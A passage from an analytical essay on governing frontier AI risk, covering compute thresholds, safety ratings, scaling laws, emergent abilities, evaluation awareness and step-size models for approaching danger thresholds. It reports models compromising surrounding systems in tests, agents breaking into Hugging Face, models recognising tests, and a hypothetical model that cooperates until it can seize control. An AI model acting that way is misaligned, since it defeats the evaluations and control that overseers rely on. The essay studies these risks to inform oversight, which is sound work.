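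Ord also points out that published or stolen weights matter less in such a world, because whoever holds them needs many chips to get the best results. This would make the worst combination less dangerous, at least in the hands of people without much money. His objection has less force if developers use the extra computing during training, for example to produce better reasoning for the next model to learn from. A broad count of training compute would include this extra computing.

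Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies to examine, because nearly all frontier models are likely to exceed them. The laws also use criteria other than compute. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its number of users, and California imposes its strictest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law treats a company just over the threshold as more permissive than one just under it.

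### Safety ratings of companies

A rating can cover things that compute doesn't measure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but no company scored above a D for its planning against existential risk, a shared weakness that the overall grades alone don't show.

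Ratings can still do some good. A customer can understand a grade without reading hundreds of pages of test results, and a company may improve its practices to avoid a bad grade. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes his firm's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety.

Ranking developers is difficult because the result depends on the weight given to each area. Suppose company X scores 9 for preventing misuse and 3 for keeping control of its models, while Y scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, X leads by 6 to 5.5. On the same evidence, Y leads if preventing misuse counts for less than 3/7 of the total, or about 43%.

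This happens because neither company dominates the other. If X scored better in one area and at least as well in the other, it would rank first under any positive weights. Whenever neither company dominates, some weights put X first and others put Y first. A rating agency can defend its weights, but choosing them is a judgement about which harms matter most.

A good rating doesn't show how much danger a company creates. A careless developer with a weak model may deserve a lower rating than a careful developer at the frontier and still impose less risk on everyone else. The rating is a better guide than the level of risk for choosing a trustworthy supplier, but a regulator trying to reduce total risk would also need to know how capable each company's models are and who can use them.

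### Why a vote may never settle

Weitzman's supermajority rule finds the best level for a group that votes on a single scale. With more than one scale, the votes can form a cycle in which option A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Suppose three companies vote on joint limits for capability and access, each set from 0 to 10. Company A wants a powerful model for few users, with capability at 8 and access at 2, written (8, 2). B wants a weak model for many users (2, 8), and C wants a weak model for few (2, 2). A company's loss is the sum of the squared differences between each limit and the one it wants.

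| Limits on capability and access | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 36 | 36 | 0 | 72 |
| (4, 4) | 20 | 20 | 8 | 48 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 40 | 4 | 60 |

Starting from (2, 2), A and B outvote C and move to (4, 4). A and C then outvote B to reduce access, which gives (4, 2). Finally, B and C outvote A to reduce capability, which returns the group to (2, 2), where A and B again prefer (4, 4). Everyone's preferences stay the same throughout, but a different pair forms the majority at each step.

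Weitzman's rule does not prevent this. With λ = 0.6, raising the limits requires 60% of the votes and lowering them requires 40%, so two companies out of three can pass each of these changes. The rule also does not specify how many votes a proposal needs if it raises one limit and lowers the other. When votes can cycle, the result may depend on who decides what to vote on and when to stop. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, under majority voting on several dimensions, a person who controls the agenda can usually lead the group from any starting point to any other.

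A stricter quota can guarantee that some option survives every vote. Joseph Greenberg, an economist, proved in 1979 that with m dimensions, requiring more than m/(m + 1) of the votes is enough, provided that preferences are reasonably well behaved. With two dimensions that means more than two thirds, so all three companies must agree. This stops the cycle, but whichever of the three packages in the table came first would stay in force. With eight dimensions and ten companies, nine would have to agree to each change, including a change that made everyone more cautious. Weitzman wanted lowering the level to be easy, but this quota makes lowering it as hard as raising it.

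The companies could instead vote on one dimension at a time. Two of them want capability at 2 and two want access at 2, so the result is (2, 2). No further vote on either dimension alone would change it. But (2, 2) has the highest total loss in the table, and A and B would both prefer (4, 4).

The companies could also fix a trade-off first, so that wider access requires lower capability. If the two limits must add up to 8, the companies are again choosing a point on a line. A's best point is (7, 1), B's is (1, 7) and C's is (4, 4). C's point beats any other point on the line by at least two votes to one. DeepSeek's tiers are a crude version of this trade-off, since stronger models face stricter conditions for publication.

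The companies would still have to agree on the trade-off. C would want the limits to add up to 4, whereas A and B, expecting the vote that follows, would want them to add up to 10. A and B would outvote C, and the group would end up at (5, 5) with a total loss of 54. That is much better than the result of voting on each dimension separately and only slightly worse than the best possible total of 48. But A and C would both prefer (5, 4), so the agreement lasts only as long as nobody can propose a package outside the trade-off.

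## What one scaling step reveals about the risks of the next

Any limit on capability, whether companies agree on it or one of them adopts it alone, applies to an AI model that nobody has built yet, so whoever sets the limit has to judge from existing AI models what the next one will do. In the single-decision model, an actor has only its private estimate. Developers who scale in steps, each an increase in compute, capability or release taken before the next decision, also have the results of every earlier step.

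Those results are more useful for predicting some things than others. A model's average score across many tests is fairly predictable. It is harder to predict whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, and harder still to predict whether it will be inclined to use that ability unasked.

### Average performance

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word, or word fragment, of a text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

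Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and researchers call the formulas that describe this *scaling laws*. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. With W for the number of weights and D for the amount of training text, it is

L = e + a/W^α + b/D^β

The constant e is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never entirely predictable. Researchers fit the other constants to a series of small training runs. Training compute is roughly proportional to W × D, so if a developer increases both in balance, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.15, for example, ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by 29%, and a hundred times cuts it by half. A developer can therefore use small runs to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

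The link from loss to useful skills is looser, however. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. A company about to reach a loss that a rival has already reached can therefore look at what the rival's model does, but the first company to reach that loss has no such model to examine. Capabilities also depend on post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which post-training brought out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar compute performed very differently.

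Averages over many tests are steadier than results on single tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

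| Record-setting model | Release | Score | Trend line on that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

All 13 records in this period are within 2.2 points of the line, and 2.2 points is about eight weeks of progress. When Epoch took its data on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the record and the line had since risen to about 165.

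Epoch fitted its trend line to past records, so the line makes the next model look more predictable than it is. Epoch's 90% range for a new record on 3 September ran from 162.0 to 170.8. That is about four times the average gap between records since September 2024, which is only about two points. The index is therefore a better guide to progress over a year than to the next release.

The line also depends on developers continuing to build models in much the same way. Non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained about 6 points a year, and nothing in their scores indicated that the pace would change. Extending that older line to June 2026 would have given a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

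### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If that is right, a dangerous ability could appear in one scaling step with no warning from the step before.

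Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in 2023. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts their argument that many of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. When the three plotted the same results with scores that gave partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50. Suppose also that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

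| Model | Errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 94% | 73% |

The errors fall at a constant rate, but the success rate on the long task barely seems to change until the third model. If the developer of the second model ran the full task 100 times, it would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. Two models later, more than a quarter of attempts would succeed. The developer could have predicted this quite well by measuring errors on single steps instead.

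*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect more generally. If an underlying score rises smoothly with scale but the test measures only whether it exceeds a threshold, the result can jump from fail to pass at one point.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the steps and can test each one, and that the model can do every step at least some of the time. If the model cannot do one step at all, its success rate on the whole task stays at zero however much the other 49 improve, then jumps when the missing step becomes possible. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than the formula predicts.

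Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability the model assigned to the right answer and a related measure of error. Performance on both measures still improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also found several continuous measures changing together in small models, which suggests a real internal reorganisation.

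Chance also affects whether an ability appears at a given scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run. On an addition task, their scores formed separate good and bad clusters, even on a continuous measure. If frontier models behave like this, one developer's failure to find an ability is weak evidence about its rivals' models. If an ability appears in 30% of training runs at a given level of compute, and five developers each do one run, any one of them will probably not see it, but there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The small-model results do not establish how large this effect is at the frontier, where nobody trains the same model dozens of times.

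Who was right about the curves may not matter much for predicting danger. An attacker who completes 49 of 50 steps has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing score often matches the harm better. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about what counts as mastering a task. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still useful because it gives developers a reason to look for an underlying measure that changes before the pass rate does.

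### Puzzle games and cyberattacks in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, but according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best frontier model scored 0.37%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on its standard set-up.

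Several models set records in between. The first three scores below come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the fourth comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last column treats each score as a chance of success and shows how much the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose from one record to the next.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Odds compared with previous record |
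| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 3.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 5.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 5.1 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 3.9 times |

On this scale the records rise fairly evenly, much like the later models in the 50-step example. But once the results are known, it is easy to find a scale that makes a curve look straight. A forecaster could extrapolate almost nothing from the launch scores of 0.25%, 0.26% and 0.37%. By July there was more data, and Alberto noted that if the line continued, models would master the test by the end of the year.

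The scoring exaggerates the jump. On each level, the test divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. If a model were equally efficient on every level, a score of 0.37% would mean it was 6% as efficient as the person, and 62.7% would mean 79%. That is still a very large change in six months, though a less abrupt one. (Real scores mix unsolved levels with inefficient ones, so the square root is only a rough correction.)

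The earlier models may also have been better than their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material. The second figure is OpenAI's own, and the two may not be strictly comparable, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain, while these scores imply a roughly fivefold one. Either way, a developer that underestimates its last model will be more surprised by the next one than it should be.

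The error could also be in the other direction. Claude Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the test's format was published, so Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize, however, attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning.

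Cyberattacks are a more worrying case, because the ability itself is dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and measures the length of cyber tasks they can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

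Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months of growth from there would give about 29 minutes on the slower trend and 45 on the faster one, though these figures are rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on either trend. Yet GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six.

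Six tasks are too few to show how far the models had got, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so AISI can't say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. When AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the estimate still failed to predict the next two models.

The same releases looked ordinary on broader measures. GPT-5.5 Pro was only 1.6 points above Epoch's trend line, well within the expected range. AISI also calculated a trend for software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit. Adding Mythos Preview shortened that trend's doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. A developer could have predicted general progress correctly that spring and still been badly wrong about cyberattacks.

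Capabilities can also jump without a new model. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview and found it stronger than the one it had tested earlier. The later version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety test on one version can therefore be out of date before the company announces a new model.

OpenAI's next step was just as uneven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work that gives partial credit. thezvi describes a huge jump on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline, but Sequitur Research, an outside firm, found large improvements in biology. Since testers disagree about the existing model, extrapolating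 to its successor is guesswork.

### Rare behaviour and wider release

A model may be able to do something harmful but almost never do it. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 requests on average. A test of 1,000 requests would miss the problem 37% of the time, but a million users making one request each would get about 1,000 dangerous answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it had given none so far. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

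The method assumes that −log p falls as a power of n, where p is that highest probability and n is the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The tester can therefore predict a harmful answer without having seen one in ordinary use.

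The researchers fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in each sample. They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, so they erred more often on the side of caution.

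A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method does forecast a disposition, and it applies to a choice that developers make by degrees. A company could use it to decide whether to widen access from thousands of users to millions. The forecast holds only if the new users make the same kinds of request as the testers did. Real attackers adapt to the model's answers, but those in the experiments did not.

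The method also doesn't predict the dispositions of the next model, which can differ sharply. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to compromise surrounding systems, while GPT-6 Astra never did. No trend line through Sol and its predecessors would have predicted zero. That change was an improvement, but retraining that removes one bad behavior so quickly could presumably introduce another.

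### Models that recognise tests

A result such as Astra's zero is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, and there is now a good deal of evidence that models have it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple detector using this activity picked out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the information affects the models' behavior. The paper also cites a 2026 Anthropic report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned too often that it was probably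 in a test.

Researchers dispute whether this ability grows predictably with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. It left out the Qwen family because those models showed anomalous patterns. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the claim on 11 models from three families, including Qwen, and found that it did not hold. In two of the families, larger models were sometimes no better than smaller ones at telling tests from ordinary use, or were worse.

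The cues may also change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models reacted to the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned from its content. Testers can easily change a prompt's format, but it is much harder to make an invented situation convincing to a model that thinks about whether it makes sense. Singh and Chaudhary changed the behaviour in about 71% of cases on average by both cleaning up the prompts and adjusting the models' internal activity. But their larger models had at most about 14 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have.

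According to its system card, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that this amounts to losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

A model's test results can improve from one scaling step to the next while its real behaviour gets worse, if it also gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 5%. If its successor misbehaves in 20% of real situations but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2% even though the true rate has doubled. Nobody has shown that this has happened to any real model, and a model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. But testers can't rule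 it out from a series of improving scores unless they can separately estimate how many tests the model recognised.

### The first system able to cause a catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject extrapolating from the safety of weaker AI systems to that of stronger ones. They argue that engineers have to develop their safety methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, then rely on those methods for the first system that is strong enough, with no second attempt if the methods fail. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

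On this view, the problem is worse than a shortage of data, because a system that could take power faces a choice that none of its predecessors faced. Suppose a model would seize control if it could, but knows that it would fail today. It then has every reason to cooperate, so it passes the same tests as a safe model. If a developer initially puts the chance that its model is of the dangerous kind at 10%, and both kinds would pass every test, then the chance is still 10% after 100 clean tests.

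If a dangerous model showed signs of danger in 2% of tests, it would pass 100 tests only 13% of the time. After 100 clean results, the developer could then lower its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.5%. Much of the disagreement is about whether weak models show such signs, and whether anyone would notice them.

People who expect gradual change think that weaker systems will reveal the risks of stronger ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that slightly weaker systems would have changed the world a great deal before any system could transform it abruptly. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Replying to Yudkowsky in 2022, he added that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in weaker systems before it becomes catastrophic, and that those systems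 could help with the research. On his view, the first system capable of a catastrophe would closely resemble others that people had already used, tested and in some cases caught misbehaving.

Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, since there must still be a first system capable enough to take control. If taking control requires many steps, the chance of success could rise as abruptly as in the 50-step task, even though the underlying skills improve smoothly. But a less capable model that tried would also have many chances to fail where its developers could see it. Developers would lose this warning only if models refrained from attempts that were likely to fail, which would require millions of copies to judge their own abilities consistently well.

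So far, models have not waited to misbehave until their developers could no longer stop them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI could still discover and stop them. They do not seem to have been trying to seize control of anything larger, so their carelessness is only limited evidence of how a system with that aim would behave. Models are getting better at recognizing evaluations, which is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view because a model that can tell when people are watching is less likely to give itself away. Christiano's argument also depends on the last model resembling the next one, which is more likely when the scaling step between them is small.

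## Choosing the size of a step toward a danger threshold of unknown position

A small step keeps the next model close to the last one, but how much this lowers the danger depends on what the developer can learn before taking another. In a simple model that shows this, a single decision-maker starts at level 0 and wants to reach 6, and a danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10.

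### Small steps without warnings

Suppose that nothing unusual happens below the threshold and that crossing it does all the harm at once. A single jump to 6 then crosses it with a probability of 60%. With six steps of 1, the first crosses it with probability 1/10, the second with probability 1/9 if the first was safe, and so on. The chance that all six are safe is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/10

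so the risk is again 60%. Sixty steps of 0.1 would give the same figure.

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, reaches this conclusion for natural resources that collapse if people use too much of them. One of his examples is a freshwater reservoir that seawater will spoil if the water table falls too low, but the geology is too complex for anyone to know the critical level. Users who draw more water learn only whether the new level is safe, not how much closer they are to the danger. They therefore gain nothing by splitting an increase into steps, and they expand either once, at the start, or never.

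Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a safe level of x is worth x a year forever, and crossing the threshold leaves nothing. Starting from 0, the best level maximises x(10 − x)/10, which gives 5. Someone who pauses at 3 and finds it safe then maximises x(10 − x)/7. The answer is still 5, so the pause only postpones the benefits. Someone already at 5 or above should stay there.

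Small steps help if the damage grows with the distance past the threshold and the decision-maker notices the crossing at once. If a jump to 6 crosses the threshold, it goes 3 units too far on average. With steps of 0.5, the average excess is 0.25. The chance of crossing is still 60%, but the damage is much smaller. Diekert gives this as one reason why the decision-maker in *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) learns about a climate threshold over many periods. The other reason is that the economy in the model takes time to build up capital and so can't jump. In the paper's simulations, the possibility of tipping makes the best carbon tax rise more over time and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

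Going slowly can also add risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes *step hazard*, the danger of advancing AI to a stronger model, from *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given strength in operation. Step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast, while state hazard builds up every month. If state hazard is 1% a month, it adds up to about 6% over a six-month advance and about 11% over a twelve-month one, unless someone uses the extra time to make the models safer.

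### The width of the warning zone

Small steps become more valuable if there is a *warning zone*, a range just below the threshold where tests or incidents can show that the threshold is near. Let w be the width of this zone. The decision-maker tests at the start and after every step of size s, and stops at the first warning.

If w is 2 and the threshold is at 7.3, a warning is possible from 5.3 upwards. A developer taking steps of 1 tests at 6 and finds the danger. With steps of 5, the developer tests at 5, finds nothing, and then jumps to 10, past the threshold.

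A perfect test covers the w units above it, out of the s units before the next test. The chance of missing the zone is therefore

1 − w/s if s is larger than w, and zero otherwise

This is exact when the steps divide the range evenly. With w = 2, steps of 5 miss the zone 60% of the time, steps of 2.5 miss it 20% of the time, and steps of 2 never miss it. Steps smaller than 2 add no further benefit if the tests are perfect.

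But nobody knows the zone's width, w, for AI, and planning for its average value is risky. If w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5, its average is 2, but steps of 2 miss the zone 37.5% of the time. The safe choice is a step no larger than the narrowest plausible zone.

Developers also can't set the size of a step exactly, because they choose the compute first and discover the resulting capability afterward. Suppose they plan steps of 2 units, but half turn out to be 1 unit long and half 3. The threshold is three times as likely to lie within a long step as within a short one, and a long step that crosses it skips the zone a third of the time. The chance of missing the warning is then 25% instead of zero. Most models of tipping points leave out this uncertainty about step size. According to *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025), existing studies treat the threshold's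 position as the only outside source of uncertainty.

A rule that calls for tests only when a developer notices a jump in performance can prompt them too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that the jump may already be larger than the developer's protective measures can handle, and recommends testing frequently and at regular intervals.

### Imperfect tests and shared blind spots

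Now suppose each test inside the warning zone detects the danger only 60% of the time. With w = 2, steps of 2 allow one test inside the zone, which has a 40% chance of missing the danger. Steps of 0.5 allow four tests, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4^4, or 2.6%.

Test errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A test suite that misses one kind of attack will miss it again after the next step, and a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise a similar one. Suppose a quarter of dangers can't be detected by any test, and each test finds the others 80% of the time. A single test still detects 60% of dangers (80% of 75%), but repeating it helps much less than it would if errors were independent.

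| Step size | Tests inside the zone | Warning missed, independent errors | Warning missed, shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.6% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.07% | 25.0% |

If every test misses the same quarter of dangers, taking smaller steps cannot bring the chance of missing a danger below 25%. Adding a different kind of test could lower it. If the second kind also missed a quarter of dangers, but independently of the first, only about 6% of dangers would get past both.

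The table applies to thresholds at least 2 units above the starting level, so that the whole warning zone lies ahead. If the threshold is just above 0, the developer can run only the starting test before reaching it. When such cases are included and errors are independent, the chance of crossing the threshold on the way to 6 is 24% with steps of 2, 12% with steps of 1 and 4.3% with steps of 0.5. These are all far below 60%, but a developer that starts testing close to the threshold benefits less from small steps.

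More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14% with three tests and 46% with twelve. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only takes a few days of retesting to resolve, but it becomes a serious problem if people start to ignore alarms.

### What surviving a step teaches

Reaching a level safely proves that the threshold is higher. The risk of the next unit then depends on the decision-maker's initial belief about where the threshold lies. The table compares three such beliefs. The first is the uniform belief used so far. The second is exponential, so every unit carries the same 10% risk. Under the third, the chance that level x is safe is 1/(1 + x).

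| Level reached safely | Risk of next unit, uniform | Exponential | 1/(1 + x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| 8 | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Under the uniform belief, the threshold must lie below 10, so each safe step narrows the range where it could be. Reaching level 5 safely raises the threshold's expected position from 5 to 7.5, but the expected distance to it falls from 5 to 2.5.

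The third belief can arise when every unit carries the same risk but nobody knows how large it is. Each safe step is then evidence that the risk is low. Two people can therefore look at the same record of safe steps and reasonably disagree about whether the next step is more or less dangerous than the last.

The record provides some evidence about which of the three beliefs is right. The chance of getting safely to level 5 is 50% under the uniform belief, 59% under the exponential one, and only 17% under the third. Survival to level 5 therefore makes the third belief less credible, although that is the belief under which survival is most reassuring.

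The shape of the belief can matter more than the starting risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each decide when to stop advancing. Disaster strikes as if the leading firm had crossed an unknown threshold. Once its rival has stopped, a firm should continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits from advancing exceeds the risk. If advancing raises profits at a rate of 15% per unit, the firm stops at about 3.3 under the uniform belief and never stops under the exponential belief. Under the third belief, which the model excludes because the risk falls as the firm advances, a firm at 0 would refuse a small step, but a firm that had already reached 6 would continue indefinitely.

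The decision-maker learns more from a clean test than from survival. At level 5 under the uniform belief, the threshold has a 40% chance of lying within the next 2 units. One clean result from a test with a 60% detection rate lowers this chance to 21%, and a clean result from a perfect test would lower it to zero.

### Harm that arrives late

The discussion so far has assumed that crossing the threshold causes harm immediately. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models harm that comes after a random delay, and nobody sees the crossing itself. Its first example is the Greenland ice sheet. The world may have passed the temperature that dooms the ice sheet in the 1970s or may not have reached it yet, and the ice responds too slowly for anyone to tell.

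They call the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, given that no catastrophe has happened so far, the *legacy of the past*. In the example with the uniform belief, suppose the delay between crossing the threshold and the harm averages two months, and the harm is equally likely to strike in any month once it is pending. If the level rises by one unit a month, then after six months there is a 40% chance that the threshold is still ahead, a 19% chance that it has been crossed but the harm has not struck, and a 41% chance that the catastrophe has already happened. If no catastrophe has happened, the legacy is 19/(19 + 40), or 32%.

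| How the level rose to 6 | Legacy on arrival | After 2 quiet months | After 4 quiet months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In one jump | 60% | 36% | 17% |
| One unit a month | 32% | 15% | 6% |
| Half a unit a month | 20% | 8% | 3% |

A slower climb leaves a smaller legacy, but only because more of the harm has already occurred. By the time the decision-maker reaches 6, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is zero after a jump and 50% after the slowest climb. The slow climb is safer only if the first signs of harm are survivable and lead the decision-maker to turn back.

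Waiting between steps works better if the wait is long compared with the delay before harm appears. After a wait of three times the average delay, there is a 95% chance that any pending harm has appeared. With an average delay of two months, that wait is six months. A developer that takes a step every month will have several steps whose results are still unknown.

What to do about a large legacy depends on whether going back would help. Let D be the damage from a catastrophe, D′ the extra damage for each unit by which the level is higher when the catastrophe strikes, h the risk of crossing per additional unit if the threshold is still ahead, and π the legacy. Apart from a discount for the delay, the expected cost of going slightly further and staying there is

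(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′

At level 6 under the uniform belief, h is 0.25, so if D is 100 and there is no legacy, the cost is 25 per unit. If the legacy is 32% and the damage is the same at every level (D′ = 0), the cost falls to 17, so someone who fears that the catastrophe is already on its way has less reason to hold back. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the legacy is still 32% but each unit adds 40 to the damage, the cost rises to about 30, and the same fear gives them more reason to hold back.

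They illustrate both cases with a pandemic that could overwhelm the health system. A planner who puts the economy first lets infections rise, and accepts a higher final number if a catastrophe already seems likely. A planner who puts preventing deaths first orders a complete lockdown and, if no catastrophe follows, gradually lets infections return to their earlier level but no higher. A larger legacy makes this lockdown longer without changing the final level.

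For AI, the second policy would mean restricting a model, watching for delayed harm and then restoring access. A company that has published the weights cannot restrict access in this way, and may be more tempted by the fatalistic argument for going further.

### What a test is worth

Tests take time and money, so the smallest possible step is not always best. Let c be the cost of one test, including the delay it causes, and H the harm from crossing the threshold. Assume stopping at a warning prevents all of this harm.

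With perfect tests and the uniform belief, a test at level 0 detects the threshold if it lies within the next w units, which has a probability of w/10. The test is worthwhile if

c < H × w/10

With w = 2, a test should cost less than a fifth of the harm. As long as the steps are larger than w, each test covers a separate stretch, so spacing the tests further apart doesn't make any of them more valuable. The best choice is therefore to take steps of exactly w if testing is cheap enough, and otherwise to make one jump without tests. At level 5 a test is worth twice as much as at the start, because only half of the original range is left.

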